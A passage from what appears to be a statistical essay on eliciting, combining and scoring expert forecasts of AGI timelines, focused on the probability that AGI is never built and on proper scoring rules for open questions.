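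Respondents who had to supply years faced a different difficulty. If someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is never built, no number of years is long enough for the chance of AGI to reach 90%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines the raw answers to a related question, about when machines could take over every occupation. The median answer for the 90% level was 100 years, and the mean was about a million. Around 390 people answered this version, so a single answer of 400 million years would have been enough to produce that mean. Anyone who gave such an answer may have meant "never" or may have been joking, and there is no way to tell which from the data.

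Adamczewski also found that many gamma curves fitted badly. One respondent put the chance at 90% within 150 years of the survey, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. He replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three answers. This made little difference to the combined forecast, because most of the original fits were acceptable. The flexible curves also couldn't recover the chance each person gave to never, since three answers that stop at 90%, or at 40 years after the survey, don't show how the person would divide the remaining probability between late and never.

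### Asking for a year or for a probability

Experts asked for the probability of AGI by a given year can include "never" in the remaining probability, whereas experts asked for the year when AGI reaches a given probability can answer "never" only if the form offers that option. Probability questions should therefore produce later forecasts, and they do. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the chance of high-level machine intelligence reached 50% after 34 years for respondents who gave probabilities and after 17 years for those who gave years.

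The missing "never" box probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the two groups differ even at the 50% level, where few people would need the box. Only 4.1% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents used it at that level.

A later survey, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), isolates the effect at distant dates a little better, though it concerns a different event from AGI. It asked 582 AI researchers in May 2024 whether AI systems will ever have experiences of their own, such as pleasure or pain. A random half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their median chance for 2100 was 70%. The other half gave years for fixed probabilities, and their median year for a 90% chance was also 2100. The two designs did not differ significantly at a 50% chance.

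Dreksler and colleagues warn that the forecast years may be too early because respondents couldn't answer "never". They excluded any answer of 9999 or later. The number of usable answers fell from 244 at the 50% level to 239 at the 90% level, so about five people probably gave such an answer only at the 90% level. They may be like the people who ticked "never" on Müller and Bostrom's form.

In the 2022 forecasting tournament that Hadshar described, one question asked only for the date when an AI system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test and several other tests. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120, which leaves at most 5% for everything after 2120, including never. When asked for the probability of AGI by 2100, they left a 25% chance that it would not arrive by then. The date question had an easier target, which explains part of the gap.

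The tournament's participants also gave inconsistent answers as a group. In a survey afterwards, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, but 38% agreed that AGI "will arise within the next 50 years", meaning by the end of 2072. Among the experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. People seem to need less conviction to agree with a statement than to give it a probability above one half.

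This makes some recent headline dates hard to compare with the AI panel's. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 survey of people who work in national security, reports that the median respondent was 90% confident of AGI by 2040. Taken literally, that means the median respondent gave at most a 10% chance that AGI is never built. The panel's answers put the chance of AGI by 2039 at about 20%. That 70-point gap is too large to be explained by the form of the question alone, and the two groups also have different expertise and probably different ideas of AGI.

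### First whether, then when

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel separately whether and when AGI would be built. Panelists first gave the chance of AGI before 2100, then dates assuming it arrives by then. Multiplying their median answers gave an overall chance of about 40% that AGI arrives by 2050.

Such a product of medians is only approximate, and three invented experts show how large the error can be.

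| Expert | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain but slow | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| In between | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Soon or never | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| **Median** | **80%** | **50%** | **27%** |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median of the experts' own overall chances is 27%. The 40% would be right if the experts who were most confident of arrival also gave the earliest dates, because the same expert would then be in the middle on both questions. But an expert could realistically expect AGI soon or never. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts on "digital minds", meaning computers with experiences of their own, and at least one respondent expected AGI either soon or not for a long time.

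The two-step design also can't distinguish AGI arriving late from AGI never being built. The table compares the answers someone would give under Forecast A and under Forecast B, which includes no chance that AGI is never built but a 20% chance of a very low hazard rate.

| Question | Answer under Forecast A | Answer under Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest of the five AI@50 boxes | Within 10 years | Within 10 years |
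| Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | 3, 20, never | 3, 20, about 1,400 |
| Chance within 10, 20 and 40 years | 31%, 51%, 69% | 32%, 51%, 70% |
| Chance within a century, then the median date if so | 79%, 14 years | 80%, 14 years |
| Chance that it ever happens | 80% | 100% |

The simplest way to estimate the probability that an event never happens is to ask experts how likely it is to ever happen. Caviola and Saad asked for the probability that digital minds are possible in principle, that anyone will ever create one, and that this will happen by 2100 and by several earlier years. The mean answers were 86.4% for possible in principle, 70.7% for ever created and 62.6% for created by 2100. Subtracting these shows that respondents gave, on average, a 13.6% chance that digital minds are impossible, 15.7% that they are possible but never created, and 8.1% that the first is created after 2100.

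| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Impossible in principle | 13.6% |
| Possible, but nobody ever creates one | 15.7% |
| Created after 2100 | 8.1% |
| Created by 2100 | 62.6% |

About half of the probability that respondents gave to "never" came from causes other than impossibility. The exact numbers deserve little weight, because Caviola and Saad think they probably recruited too many people who take digital minds seriously. The order of the questions may also have mattered. One respondent described starting from the "ever" figure and setting the chance by 2100 slightly below it. If many people did this, the 8% for arrivals after 2100 reflects how people adjust a number more than their expectations for the 22nd century.

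Dreksler and colleagues had all respondents estimate the chance that no AI system will ever have subjective experience, whichever version of the date questions they had received. The median was 10% and the mean was 28.7%, with quartiles of 1% and 50%. A quarter of these researchers put the chance at 50% or more, but they could not express this in date questions that required a year.

### Conditions that remove a cause of never

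Some survey questions exclude some of the ways AGI might never be built. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science "continues without major negative disruption". In an earlier survey, from 2011, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked people to assume that no global catastrophe halts progress. The answers are forecasts for a safer world than the real one, and readers often quote them without the condition.

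The condition lowers the never share more for respondents who expect slower AI progress. Consider a respondent who accepts the short list of causes from the end of the last section: a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, plus small yearly risks of a terminal catastrophe and a lasting ban. If this person counts both the catastrophe and the ban as disruptions, the condition lowers their never share to 10%. Without the condition, it would be 11.9% with an arrival hazard of 5% a year and 41.4% with a hazard of 0.2%. Some respondents might not count a ban on AI as a disruption of science, and the wording is unclear on this.

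Grace and colleagues included this instruction in their question about tasks but not in their question about occupations. They told respondents to both questions to "think feasibility, not adoption", so neither forecast accounts for the possibility that people could build the machines but decide not to. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116, although a machine that can do every task could presumably do every job. The missing instruction may explain some of the 69-year gap. But respondents to the occupations question had also just estimated dates for four particular jobs and tried to think of one that would be among the last to be automated, which probably made them more cautious. Measuring the instruction's effect would require a survey that gives it to a random half of the people who answer the same question.

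Caviola and Saad set no such condition, and their respondents did consider disruption. When explaining their dates, respondents mentioned a catastrophe happening first far more often than any other obstacle.

### Combining the answers

Suppose three experts agree that AGI has a hazard of 5% a year if it is ever built, but put the chance that it is never built at 0%, 20% and 70%. The first two are Forecasts C and A. The common ways to combine the three forecasts give quite different results.

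| Method | Date of a 50% chance | Date of a 90% chance | Never share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the dates, leaving out "never" | 17 years | 46 years | Not reported |
| Median, with "never" counted as the latest date | 20 years | Never | 20% |
| Average of the three curves | 25 years | Never | 30% |

Leaving out the "never" answers gives a 90% date of 46 years, the answer of the one expert who is sure that AGI will arrive. It also gives the other experts less weight the more they doubt that it will.

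The median can be used even when some experts answer "never", but it doesn't reflect how far the minority's answers are from the majority's. If 60 of 100 experts are certain AGI will arrive and 40 are certain it never will, the median probability of "never" is zero. Adamczewski found a roughly similar split in opinion on the automation of all occupations. For the years 2080 and 2100, the fitted curves formed one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. When opinion is split this way, a few people changing their minds can move the median a long way.

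Averaging the curves is equivalent to picking an expert at random and adopting that person's forecast, so it keeps the minority's view. The average chances of arrival by 2100, arrival after 2100 and never also always add up to 100%, whereas medians may not. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the median chance of arrival by 2100 was 70% and the median chance that AGI is never built was 10%, which seems to leave 20% for arrival after 2100. The means were 61% and 29%, which leave 10%.

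A few careless answers of "100% never" noticeably raise an average. According to Adamczewski, the average curve for all occupations in the AI Impacts data reaches an 80% chance only in 2843. That date comes from the tails of fitted curves, since no respondent answered a question about years that late. He prefers the median, mostly because it gives the same result whether it is taken over years or over probabilities, but he has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

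He also considered taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme forecasts more influence. Combining 1% with 10% gives about 3.2%, and combining 0.1% with 10% gives 1.0%, while the ordinary average of each pair is close to 5%. But the method fails when people answer 0% or 100%, as many did. If experts were estimating the chance that AGI is never built, a single answer of 0% would make the combined figure zero, however much doubt the others had.

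The average of the individual curves seems the best single summary of the probability that experts give to AGI never being built, provided that the quartiles appear beside it. From an average of 29% and quartiles of 1% and 50%, readers can see that experts are divided, which they couldn't tell from the average or the median alone.

### A sequence of questions

A survey can avoid most of these problems with six short steps, each of which takes the respondent's earlier answers into account.

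1. **Ever.** "What is the chance that this event will happen at any time in the future, however distant?" The form defines the event and tells respondents to allow for extinction, bans and anything else that could prevent it.
2. **By a fixed year.** "What is the chance that it will happen by the end of 2100?" The form rejects any answer above the one for "ever", then shows the respondent what is left: for example, 8% after 2100 and 20% never.
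3. **Dates, if it happens by then.** "Suppose it happens by the end of 2100. By what year is there a 25%, 50% and 75% chance that it has happened?" Everyone who gives it some chance by 2100 can answer this with a real year.
4. **Check.** The form multiplies the answers and displays the overall chance for a few years, such as 2030, 2040 and 2050. Respondents can then change anything that looks wrong to them.
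5. **Reasons.** Respondents divide their never share among impossibility, extinction or collapse, a lasting ban, lack of interest, and the wording of the definition. A reader who assumes no catastrophe can then remove that part alone.
6. **A nearer event.** Respondents forecast something that will be settled within a few years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that experts have no track record on AGI itself. It also cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 and another quarter gave only 30%. When forecasts differ that much, the outcome shows which group was closer.

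The organisers should ask a random half of the respondents about dates first, and ask the other half first whether AGI will ever be built, to measure how strongly the opening question influences the other answers. They should also publish each person's full set of answers without names, so that other researchers can calculate overall chances person by person instead of multiplying medians, and can combine the probabilities of "never" by whichever method they prefer.

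## Scoring with the logarithmic rule

When an evaluator scores experts' forecasts, some events will have happened on a known date and other questions will still be open. The logarithmic rule treats both cases the same way. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the forecast gave to what the evaluator observed. Lower penalties are better.

### One penalty for an arrival, another for an open question

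The evaluator fixes an evaluation date τ years after the forecast. Let π be the forecast probability that the event never happens, f_u the density of its date if the event happens, and S_u the corresponding survival function.

If the event came at time t, before τ, the penalty is

−ln[(1 − π) f_u(t)].

If it has not come by τ, the penalty is

−ln[π + (1 − π) S_u(τ)].

Statisticians multiply these two expressions, without the logarithms, when they fit a cure model. The forecaster with the lowest total penalty is therefore the one whose forecasts made the whole record most likely. The penalty for an event that never happens would be −ln π, which is 1.61 for Forecast A, but no evaluator can wait long enough to confirm that it never happens.

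Suppose Forecast A has an evaluation date 50 years away. If the event happens at year 10, A's density at that time is 0.8 × 0.05 × e^(−0.5) = 0.0243 per year, and the penalty is 3.72. If the event has not happened by year 50, A's probability for that outcome is 26.6%, and the penalty is 1.33.

### Separating whether from when

With unlimited time, the penalty would split into two scores. Logarithms turn products into sums, so an arrival at time t costs

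−ln(1 − π) − ln f_u(t),

and "never" costs −ln π. The terms in π are the log penalty for a yes-or-no question, "Will it ever happen?" The other term is a penalty for the date, which applies only if the event arrives. For A and an arrival after ten years, the yes-or-no question costs 0.22 and the date costs 3.50, which add up to 3.72.

An evaluator who stops at τ can't score "ever", so the yes-or-no question becomes "Will it happen by τ?" A forecast answers this with F(τ) = (1 − π)(1 − S_u(τ)). Writing f(t) for (1 − π) f_u(t), an arrival costs

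−ln F(τ) − ln[f(t) / F(τ)],

and an open question costs −ln[1 − F(τ)]. With τ at 50 years, A's F(τ) is 73.4%, and an arrival after ten years costs 0.31 for the yes-or-no question and 3.41 for the date. The total is again 3.72. Holzmann and Klar (2016), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, prove a general version of this split. It lets an evaluator combine a score for whether the outcome falls in some region with a score for where in the region it falls.

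The never share now appears only inside F(τ), together with the late arrivals, so the evaluator can't grade it separately.

### Why honest forecasts do best

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't lower their expected penalty by reporting something other than what they believe. The log penalty with an evaluation date is proper.

Suppose the forecaster believes that the event has density g(t) up to τ and a probability G of not having come by τ, but reports f(t) and S instead. The expected extra penalty from misreporting is

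D = ∫₀^τ g(t) ln[g(t) / f(t)] dt + G ln(G / S).

For any positive x, ln x is at most x − 1. Applying this to f/g and to S/G gives

D ≥ ∫₀^τ [g(t) − f(t)] dt + (G − S).

The integral of g is 1 − G and the integral of f is 1 − S, so the right-hand side is (S − G) + (G − S) = 0. Misreporting therefore never improves the expected score, and leaves it unchanged only if f equals g at almost every date up to τ and S equals G.

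The proof makes no assumption about π, so it covers forecasts that give some probability to the event never happening. Taggart and colleagues derive the same result from a general theorem and note that it still holds when the event may never occur.

The proof also shows that, if τ is 50 years, the forecaster gets the same penalty however they divide A's 26.6% between "never" and "after year 50". Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, show that every scoring rule that uses only the observed data has this limit. A good log score is therefore evidence for a forecast's curve up to the evaluation date, but little evidence for its never share.

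### Forecast A against Forecast C

Forecast C has the same 5% hazard as A but gives no probability to the event never happening. The table shows the penalties for A and C, with densities measured per year.

| What the evaluator observes | A's penalty | C's penalty | A minus C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after 10 years | 3.72 | 3.50 | +0.22 |
| Event after 50 years | 5.72 | 5.50 | +0.22 |
| Event after 100 years | 8.22 | 8.00 | +0.22 |
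| No event by year 10 | 0.38 | 0.50 | −0.12 |
| No event by year 50 | 1.33 | 2.50 | −1.17 |
| No event by year 100 | 1.58 | 5.00 | −3.42 |

If the event happens, A's score is 0.223 worse than C's, whatever the date. The log rule uses only the density on the date the event happens, and A's density is 80% of C's on every date (−ln 0.8 = 0.223). According to *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020), the log rule and its rescaled versions are the only smooth, proper rules for continuous quantities that don't depend on the rest of the forecast.

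As long as the event hasn't happened, A's advantage over C keeps growing, because C's penalty rises by 0.05 a year without limit while A's can't exceed 1.61. Someone who moves from C to A therefore accepts a small fixed increase in penalty if the event happens, but avoids a penalty that could become very large if it doesn't. By contrast, the penalties for A and B differ by only 0.049 after a century without the event.

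A's lead on an open question is provisional, though. The penalty for an arrival is also the sum of a penalty for having waited and a penalty for the hazard at the end of the wait:

−ln f(t) = −ln S(t) − ln h(t).

After 99 years without the event, A would be ahead of C by about 3.4. If the event came the next year, A would end up 0.22 behind. By then A's hazard has fallen to 0.13% a year while C's is still 5%, so A's score would drop by 3.64 more than C's. Scores published while a question is still open can reverse in this way.

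### The break-even point

A's lead on a question that is still open reaches 0.223 after 16.2 years. The two forecasters therefore have the same amount at stake when the evaluation date is 16.2 years away, and A has the lower expected penalty if the true chance of arrival by then is below 50%. A puts that chance at 44% and C at 56%.

For other evaluation dates, the break-even chance is the gap on an open question divided by the sum of that gap and 0.223. The last column gives the corresponding never share, assuming the hazard given arrival is 5%.

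| Evaluation date | Chance of arrival by then, A | Break-even chance | Chance of arrival by then, C | Break-even never share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 31.5% | 35.3% | 39.3% | 10.2% |
| 16.2 years | 44.4% | 50.0% | 55.6% | 10.0% |
| 50 years | 73.4% | 84.0% | 91.8% | 8.5% |
| 100 years | 79.5% | 93.9% | 99.3% | 5.5% |

With a late evaluation date, A beats C on average even if the true never share is only 6%, which is much closer to C's zero than to A's 20%. C treats a century without the event as almost impossible, so it gets a very high log penalty if that happens. A person who used C to plan for the next century would also be badly unprepared if the event never came, although some people think the rule is too harsh.

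A single question provides little evidence about who is better. If an evaluator scores 100 unrelated events after ten years, A wins if at most 35 of them have happened. A wins about 80% of the time if A is right, and C wins nearly as often if C is right.

### Shortcuts that favour the wrong forecast

If an evaluator left out the open questions because their outcomes are unknown, C would beat A by 0.223 on every event in the sample, even if the events followed A exactly. More generally, as Holzmann and Klar describe, a log score that counts only outcomes in a chosen region favours forecasts that put too much probability there. If the evaluator counts only the events of the next ten years, a forecaster scores best by claiming that the event is certain to happen within ten years.

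Scoring only the events that have already happened can also mislead under other scoring rules. Taggart and colleagues simulated five forecasters who predicted when 10,000 products would fail. After four months, when about 21% of the products had failed, the researchers scored only those failures, using a rule based on distance instead of the logarithm. A forecaster who systematically predicted failure too early ranked ahead of one who had the same information and used it correctly. When they scored every product at six months with the log penalty, including those still working, the correct forecaster ranked first, with an average penalty of 0.55 against 0.71.

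One repair is to score only the arrivals but divide each density by F(τ), so that forecasters gain nothing by exaggerating the chance of an early arrival. Holzmann and Klar show that this version is proper but does not depend on the total probability in the region. It therefore tests only the dates, and A and C always tie on it. It can help explain why a forecaster did badly, but it is not useful for judging a never share.

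Another mistake is to treat the last day of observation as if the event had happened then. In *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues give an example where the event has a hazard of 1 and observation ends at random with the same hazard. The true forecast has an average penalty of 0.50, but a forecast with a hazard of 2 has a lower penalty, 0.31, because the evaluator is scoring the time until either the event or the end of observation, which has a hazard of 2.

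A log score that divides an open question between "never" and "late" according to each forecaster's own probabilities can rank a wrong forecast above the true distribution. Jonkers and colleagues tested a score of this kind, which recomputes its weights from the forecast under evaluation. It ranked the true distribution second in three of four simulated settings, while the ordinary log penalty ranked it first in all four. The algorithm that fits cure models does something similar, but it is used to find the best curve, not to compare rival ones.

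### Penalties depend on the unit of time

The penalty for an arrival uses a density, which depends on the unit of time. A density of 0.0243 per year is 0.0000664 per day. Changing from years to days divides every density by 365.25, which adds ln(365.25) = 5.9 to every arrival penalty. The penalty for an open question stays the same because it uses a probability, which has no unit.

| Outcome under Forecast A | Time in centuries | Time in years | Time in days |
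|---|---|---|---|
| Event after 10 years | −0.89 | 3.72 | 9.62 |
| No event by year 50 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

When time is measured in centuries, the penalty for an arrival is negative because the density per century is greater than 1. This does not mean that the forecast is unusually good.

Changing the unit of time doesn't affect the difference between two forecasters' penalties on the same question, because it adds the same amount to both. It can distort comparisons across different questions. Suppose two people both use Forecast A. One answers ten questions on which the event happens at exactly ten years, and the other answers ten that are still open at ten years. Their average penalties are 3.72 and 0.38 in years, or 9.62 and 0.38 in days, even though they made the same forecasts. An evaluator can avoid this by subtracting a benchmark's penalty from the forecaster's on each question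 and averaging the differences. The benchmark could be Forecast C or the average of everybody's curves.

The share of open questions has a similar effect. Zobolas and colleagues simulated two data sets with the same distribution of event dates. Observation ended before the event in about 24% of cases in the first set and about 64% in the second. The log penalties were much lower in the second set because more cases contributed a survival probability instead of a density. They recommend comparing rankings within each data set instead of raw scores across data sets.

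When forecasters give only a few percentiles, the evaluator has to construct a density between them. Zobolas and colleagues measured how this affects the penalty by calculating densities from fewer and fewer points on the survival curve. With all 758 points, the average penalty was 1.50 for the true curve and 3.07 for a badly fitting machine-learning model. With 16 points, the true curve's penalty rose to 1.58 and the bad model's fell to 2.50. Averaging the density over wide intervals flattens the peaks of a good forecast and fills in the gaps of a bad one. The ranking of the models hardly changed as long as they all used the same points, so an evaluator should convert every forecaster's answers in the same way.

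### Forecasts whose dates run out

Suppose someone is certain an event will happen within 20 years and thinks every date in that period is equally likely. After 19 years without the event, the forecast's remaining probability is 5% and the penalty is 3.0. About a month before the 20 years end, the remaining probability is 0.5% and the penalty is 5.3. If the event still hasn't happened when the 20 years end, the remaining probability is zero and the penalty is infinite. If the evaluator averages the scores, this one question makes the forecaster's average infinite, however good the other forecasts were.

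Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to an outcome that then happens receives an infinite penalty. This is fair in one sense, because the forecaster said the outcome was impossible. But people often leave no probability after their last date only because a form stops at a certain year, or because they drew a bar chart without considering later dates. Before forecasters submit their answers, the evaluator should therefore show them how much probability they have left after the last date.

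Moving 1% of the probability to "later or never" adds only 0.01 to the penalty for an arrival and limits the penalty for an open question to 4.6. Platforms can add a small remainder like this automatically. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a uniform 0.01 distribution that the site adds to its forecasters' densities. It also explains that when a numerical question resolves outside its range, the site scores it as a yes-or-no question, using the total probability beyond the bound. This is the open-question penalty with the end of the range as the evaluation date.

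Very narrow forecasts cause the opposite problem, because a density has no upper limit. Someone who correctly puts nearly all the probability on one afternoon gets a very large negative penalty. Metaculus limits how sharp a forecast can be, which prevents one lucky guess from deciding a contest.

### Questions that nobody ever closes

So far, the evaluator has scored every question that was still open at τ. Zobolas and colleagues considered observation that ends at a random time for each case instead of at a fixed date. The log penalty remains strictly proper if the event always happens eventually, or if observation of every case eventually ends. If both the event and the end of observation may never come, the penalty becomes improper, and a forecast with too small a never share can score better on average than the true distribution.

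In their proof, a case in which neither the event nor the end of observation ever comes produces no record, so it drops out of the average. Because the event never happens in any of these cases, that outcome is underrepresented among the scored cases, and a forecaster does best by matching the frequencies in the scored cases.

Suppose an evaluator has 100 questions. The event eventually happens in 80 of them and never happens in the other 20. Long after the 80 events have happened, the evaluator closes ten of those 20 questions, but never closes or scores the last ten. Two forecasters agree on the dates and differ only in the probability they give to the event never happening. The table leaves out the penalty for dates because it is the same for both.

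| Never share in the forecast | 80 arrivals | 10 questions closed without an event | 10 questions never closed | Total if the last ten are missing | Total if all 100 count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (correct) | 17.9 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 33.9 | 50.0 |
| 11% | 9.4 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 31.4 | 53.4 |

When the last ten questions are missing, a never share of 11% scores best, because ten of the 90 scored questions ended without the event. Any never share between about 5% and 20% scores better than the correct 20%. When all 100 questions count, the correct forecast scores best. If the evaluator made the mistake of scoring only questions where the event happened, the best never share would be zero.

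Zobolas and colleagues give a continuous example in which the event and the end of observation each have a 20% chance of never coming and otherwise a hazard of 1. A forecast that gives the event a 10% chance of never coming has an average penalty 0.0117 lower than the true forecast. By their formula, the forecast's wrong shape raises the penalty by 0.0081, but its higher probability that a case is scored at all, 98% instead of the correct 96%, lowers it by 0.0198.

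The remedy is to score every open question at a date fixed in advance, so that no case drops out and the proof above applies. If Zobolas and colleagues' example had a fixed evaluation date late enough for nearly all the arrivals to have happened, the forecast with the 10% never share would have a penalty about 0.04 higher than the true distribution's.

Zobolas and colleagues also list finite follow-up among the conditions that can make scoring rules improper. This seems too pessimistic for the log penalty if the evaluator scores the cases still open when follow-up ends. Stopping early prevents the evaluator from testing the later part of the forecast, but it doesn't give a wrong forecast a better expected score than the correct one.

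Evaluation dates can differ between questions, but they must not depend on how a question is going. If an evaluator closes a question after 10 years because the research has been abandoned, instead of waiting for the planned 100, C's penalty is 0.5 instead of 5.0. Routinely closing hopeless questions early would protect the forecasters who were most wrong about them. Jonkers and colleagues explicitly assume that the end of observation is unrelated to the date of the event, after accounting for information that the forecasters also had. A date fixed in advance satisfies this assumption.

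An evaluator can charge −ln S(τ) both for questions still open at τ and for events proved impossible, because an impossible event has certainly not happened by τ. A proof of the Jacobian conjecture, for example, became impossible once a counterexample was found. If the evaluator instead charged −ln π for events proved impossible and −ln S(τ) for open questions, forecasters would have a reason to exaggerate π, the never share. With τ at 50 years, someone who believes Forecast A could move its 6.6% for arrivals after year 50 into the never share. The penalties for arrivals by year 50 and for open questions would stay the same, but the penalty for a proven "never" would fall from 1.61 to 1.33.

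### How the rule did in simulations

Zobolas and colleagues tested the log penalty on simulated samples of 10 to 10,000 cases. For each sample size they ran 10,000 simulations, each averaging results over 1,000 random combinations of a true curve, a curve for the end of observation and a wrong forecast. They counted a violation when the wrong forecasts scored better on average than the true curves by a statistically significant margin of more than 0.0001. The log penalty had no violations at any sample size.

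This result is reassuring about ordinary survival data but gives almost no information about never shares. All the curves came from the Weibull family, in which the event always happens eventually, so the conditions under which the rule fails never arose. The design might also have missed a failure if one had occurred, because most of the randomly chosen forecasts were far from the truth. Their large penalties would probably have hidden a small advantage, such as the 0.0117 in the example above, for a forecast that was only slightly wrong.

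Their other experiment, which is closer to the remedy, compared the true curve with nine fitted models on 100 test sets. Observation of each case stopped at a fixed time, if not earlier. With 1,000 cases in each test set, every model had a higher log penalty than the true curve in every test set, and the logarithmic rule separated good models from bad ones more clearly than the alternatives based on squared error. With 25 cases or fewer, a wrong model occasionally scored better than the true curve by chance. Zobolas and colleagues recommend at least 50 to 100 cases for a reliable comparison and suggest that future simulations include mixture cure models, which would test the rule on forecasts like A.

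## Scoring by distance, quantiles and fixed horizons

The logarithmic penalty for an arrival depends only on the density the forecast gave to the date on which the event happened. Someone who put all their probability on 2049 therefore gets an infinite penalty whether the event comes in 2050 or in 2350. Many evaluators want near misses to cost less, and weather forecasters often use a rule with that property, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). At every future time s, the evaluator compares F(s), the forecast chance that the event has happened by then, with the outcome, which is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. The score adds up the squared gaps. For an event at time t,

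CRPS = ∫₀ᵗ F(s)² ds + ∫ₜ^∞ [1 − F(s)]² ds.

The CRPS is a length of time. If a forecaster names a single date with certainty, it is the number of years between that date and the event.

### A gap that never closes

The rule fails when a forecast gives some probability to the event never happening. Forecast A's F(s) climbs towards 80% but never exceeds it, so once the event has happened, the gap between F(s) and 1 is always at least 0.2. If the event happens after ten years, every year after that adds at least 0.2² = 0.04 to the penalty, which therefore grows without limit.

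| Years counted | A's penalty | C's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.6 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 10.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,100 | 50.2 | 4.3 |
| No limit | infinite | 4.3 |

Moving the end of the count from 100 to 1,100 years adds 40 to A's penalty, although nothing relevant to the forecast happened in the added years. The increase comes from the 20% that A gave to "never", which adds 0.04 to the penalty each year.

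If the event never happens, the penalty is infinite for C as well as A, because each distant year adds almost 1 to C's penalty and 0.64 to A's. Even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities has an infinite expected penalty. If A is exactly right, for example, each distant year adds 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 to its expected penalty.

Taggart and colleagues state the usual condition for the CRPS, that every forecast must have a finite mean date. Forecast B barely meets it. If the event happens after ten years, B's penalty is 46, of which 36 comes from the years after the first century. A and B give nearly the same probabilities for that century, and C's whole penalty is 4.3, so a ranking by ordinary CRPS would mostly reflect what the forecasters thought about dates more than a century away.

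### Stopping the count at a horizon

The simplest repair is to choose a horizon τ in advance and stop counting there:

CRPS_τ = ∫₀^τ [F(s) − 1(t ≤ s)]² ds,

where 1(t ≤ s) is 1 if the event has happened by time s and 0 if it has not. The penalty is now finite for every forecast, and the evaluator can calculate it even if the question is still open at τ.

To see why the rule is proper, suppose the forecaster believes that the event will have happened by time s with probability G(s) but reports F(s). The expected squared gap at that time is

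[F(s) − G(s)]² + G(s)[1 − G(s)].

The forecaster's report affects only the first term, so the expected penalty for misreporting is the sum of [F(s) − G(s)]² over all times up to τ. It is zero only if the report matches the belief throughout that period. Taggart and colleagues prove this in *Localizing strictly proper scoring rules* as a case of a general method in which the evaluator applies the same cut-off to the forecast and the outcome. The proof still holds if the event may never happen, and forecasters need not give probabilities beyond τ, since the score doesn't use them.

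With a horizon of 100 years, the penalties for A and C are as follows.

| What the evaluator observes | A's penalty | C's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Event after 10 years | 10.2 | 4.3 |
| Event after 50 years | 17.4 | 23.3 |
| No event by year 100 | 45.0 | 70.3 |

Under the logarithmic rule, C beats A by the same margin whenever the event happens. Here C beats A only if the event happens in the first 33 years. After that, C's near-certainty that the event had already happened is penalized more than the 20% probability A gives to the event never happening.

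If the hazard given arrival really is 5%, C beats A on average when the true probability that the event never happens is below 10%, and loses when it is above. This break-even point is the same for every horizon, because at 10% A and C are equally far from the truth at each date. Under the log rule with a 100-year horizon, the break-even point is 5.5%.

If A is right, reporting C instead adds an average of 2.8 years to the penalty over the century, while reporting B adds only 0.003 years, or about a day. So this rule is no better than the log rule at distinguishing a chance that the event never happens from a chance that it happens very late.

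### Two ways to spoil the repair

In *Countdown Regression*, Avati, Duan and colleagues (2018) proposed a version of the CRPS for predicting when patients will die. The rule scores a forecast over the whole future if the patient has died, but only up to the end of observation if the patient is still alive then. David Rindt and others later showed that the rule is improper, as Zobolas and colleagues recount. Avati and colleagues had argued that it was proper because it amounted to a weighted CRPS, but the weights depend on the outcome.

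The rule doesn't work for forecasts that assign some probability to the event never happening. It gives them an infinite penalty whenever the event happens, so a forecaster does best by claiming that the event is certain to happen eventually.

Scoring only the events that have happened also undermines the repair, as in Taggart and colleagues' product simulation. Each product goes through three stages, which last three months, two months and one month on average. Some forecasters know how long each product's early stages lasted and have to predict the rest. The table gives their average penalties in months.

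| Forecaster | Only failures in the first 4 months | All products, 6-month horizon | All products, 12-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the overall pattern | 1.749 | 0.627 | 1.339 |
| Knows the first stage | 0.841 | 0.440 | 0.920 |
| Knows two stages and is right about the third | 0.315 | 0.232 | 0.479 |
| Knows two stages, expects the third to be half as long | 0.237 | 0.275 | 0.558 |
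| Knows two stages, expects the third to be three times as long | 1.127 | 0.380 | 0.943 |

Scoring only the products that have already failed favours the forecaster who expects a short last stage, because those products tend to be the ones whose last stage was short. When every product is scored, the correct forecaster ranks first at both horizons.

The horizon can still change the ranking of forecasters who are wrong or less informed. At six months, the one who expects failure too late beats the one who knows only the first stage, and at twelve months the order reverses. A plot of the average squared gap at each date shows why, since the two curves cross between six and seven months. An evaluator should therefore publish that plot beside the total, or at least fix the horizon before seeing any scores.

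### Floods that mostly did not come

Taggart and colleagues also used the cut-off score on the Australian river forecasts, where in most cases no flood followed. The Bureau of Meteorology runs two forecasting systems for eight places on the Nepean–Hawkesbury river system near Sydney, one producing 12 simulated futures and the other 32. If three of 12 simulations reach the flood level within the week, the forecast chance of a flood that week is 25%, and the other 75% covers both a later flood and no flood at all.

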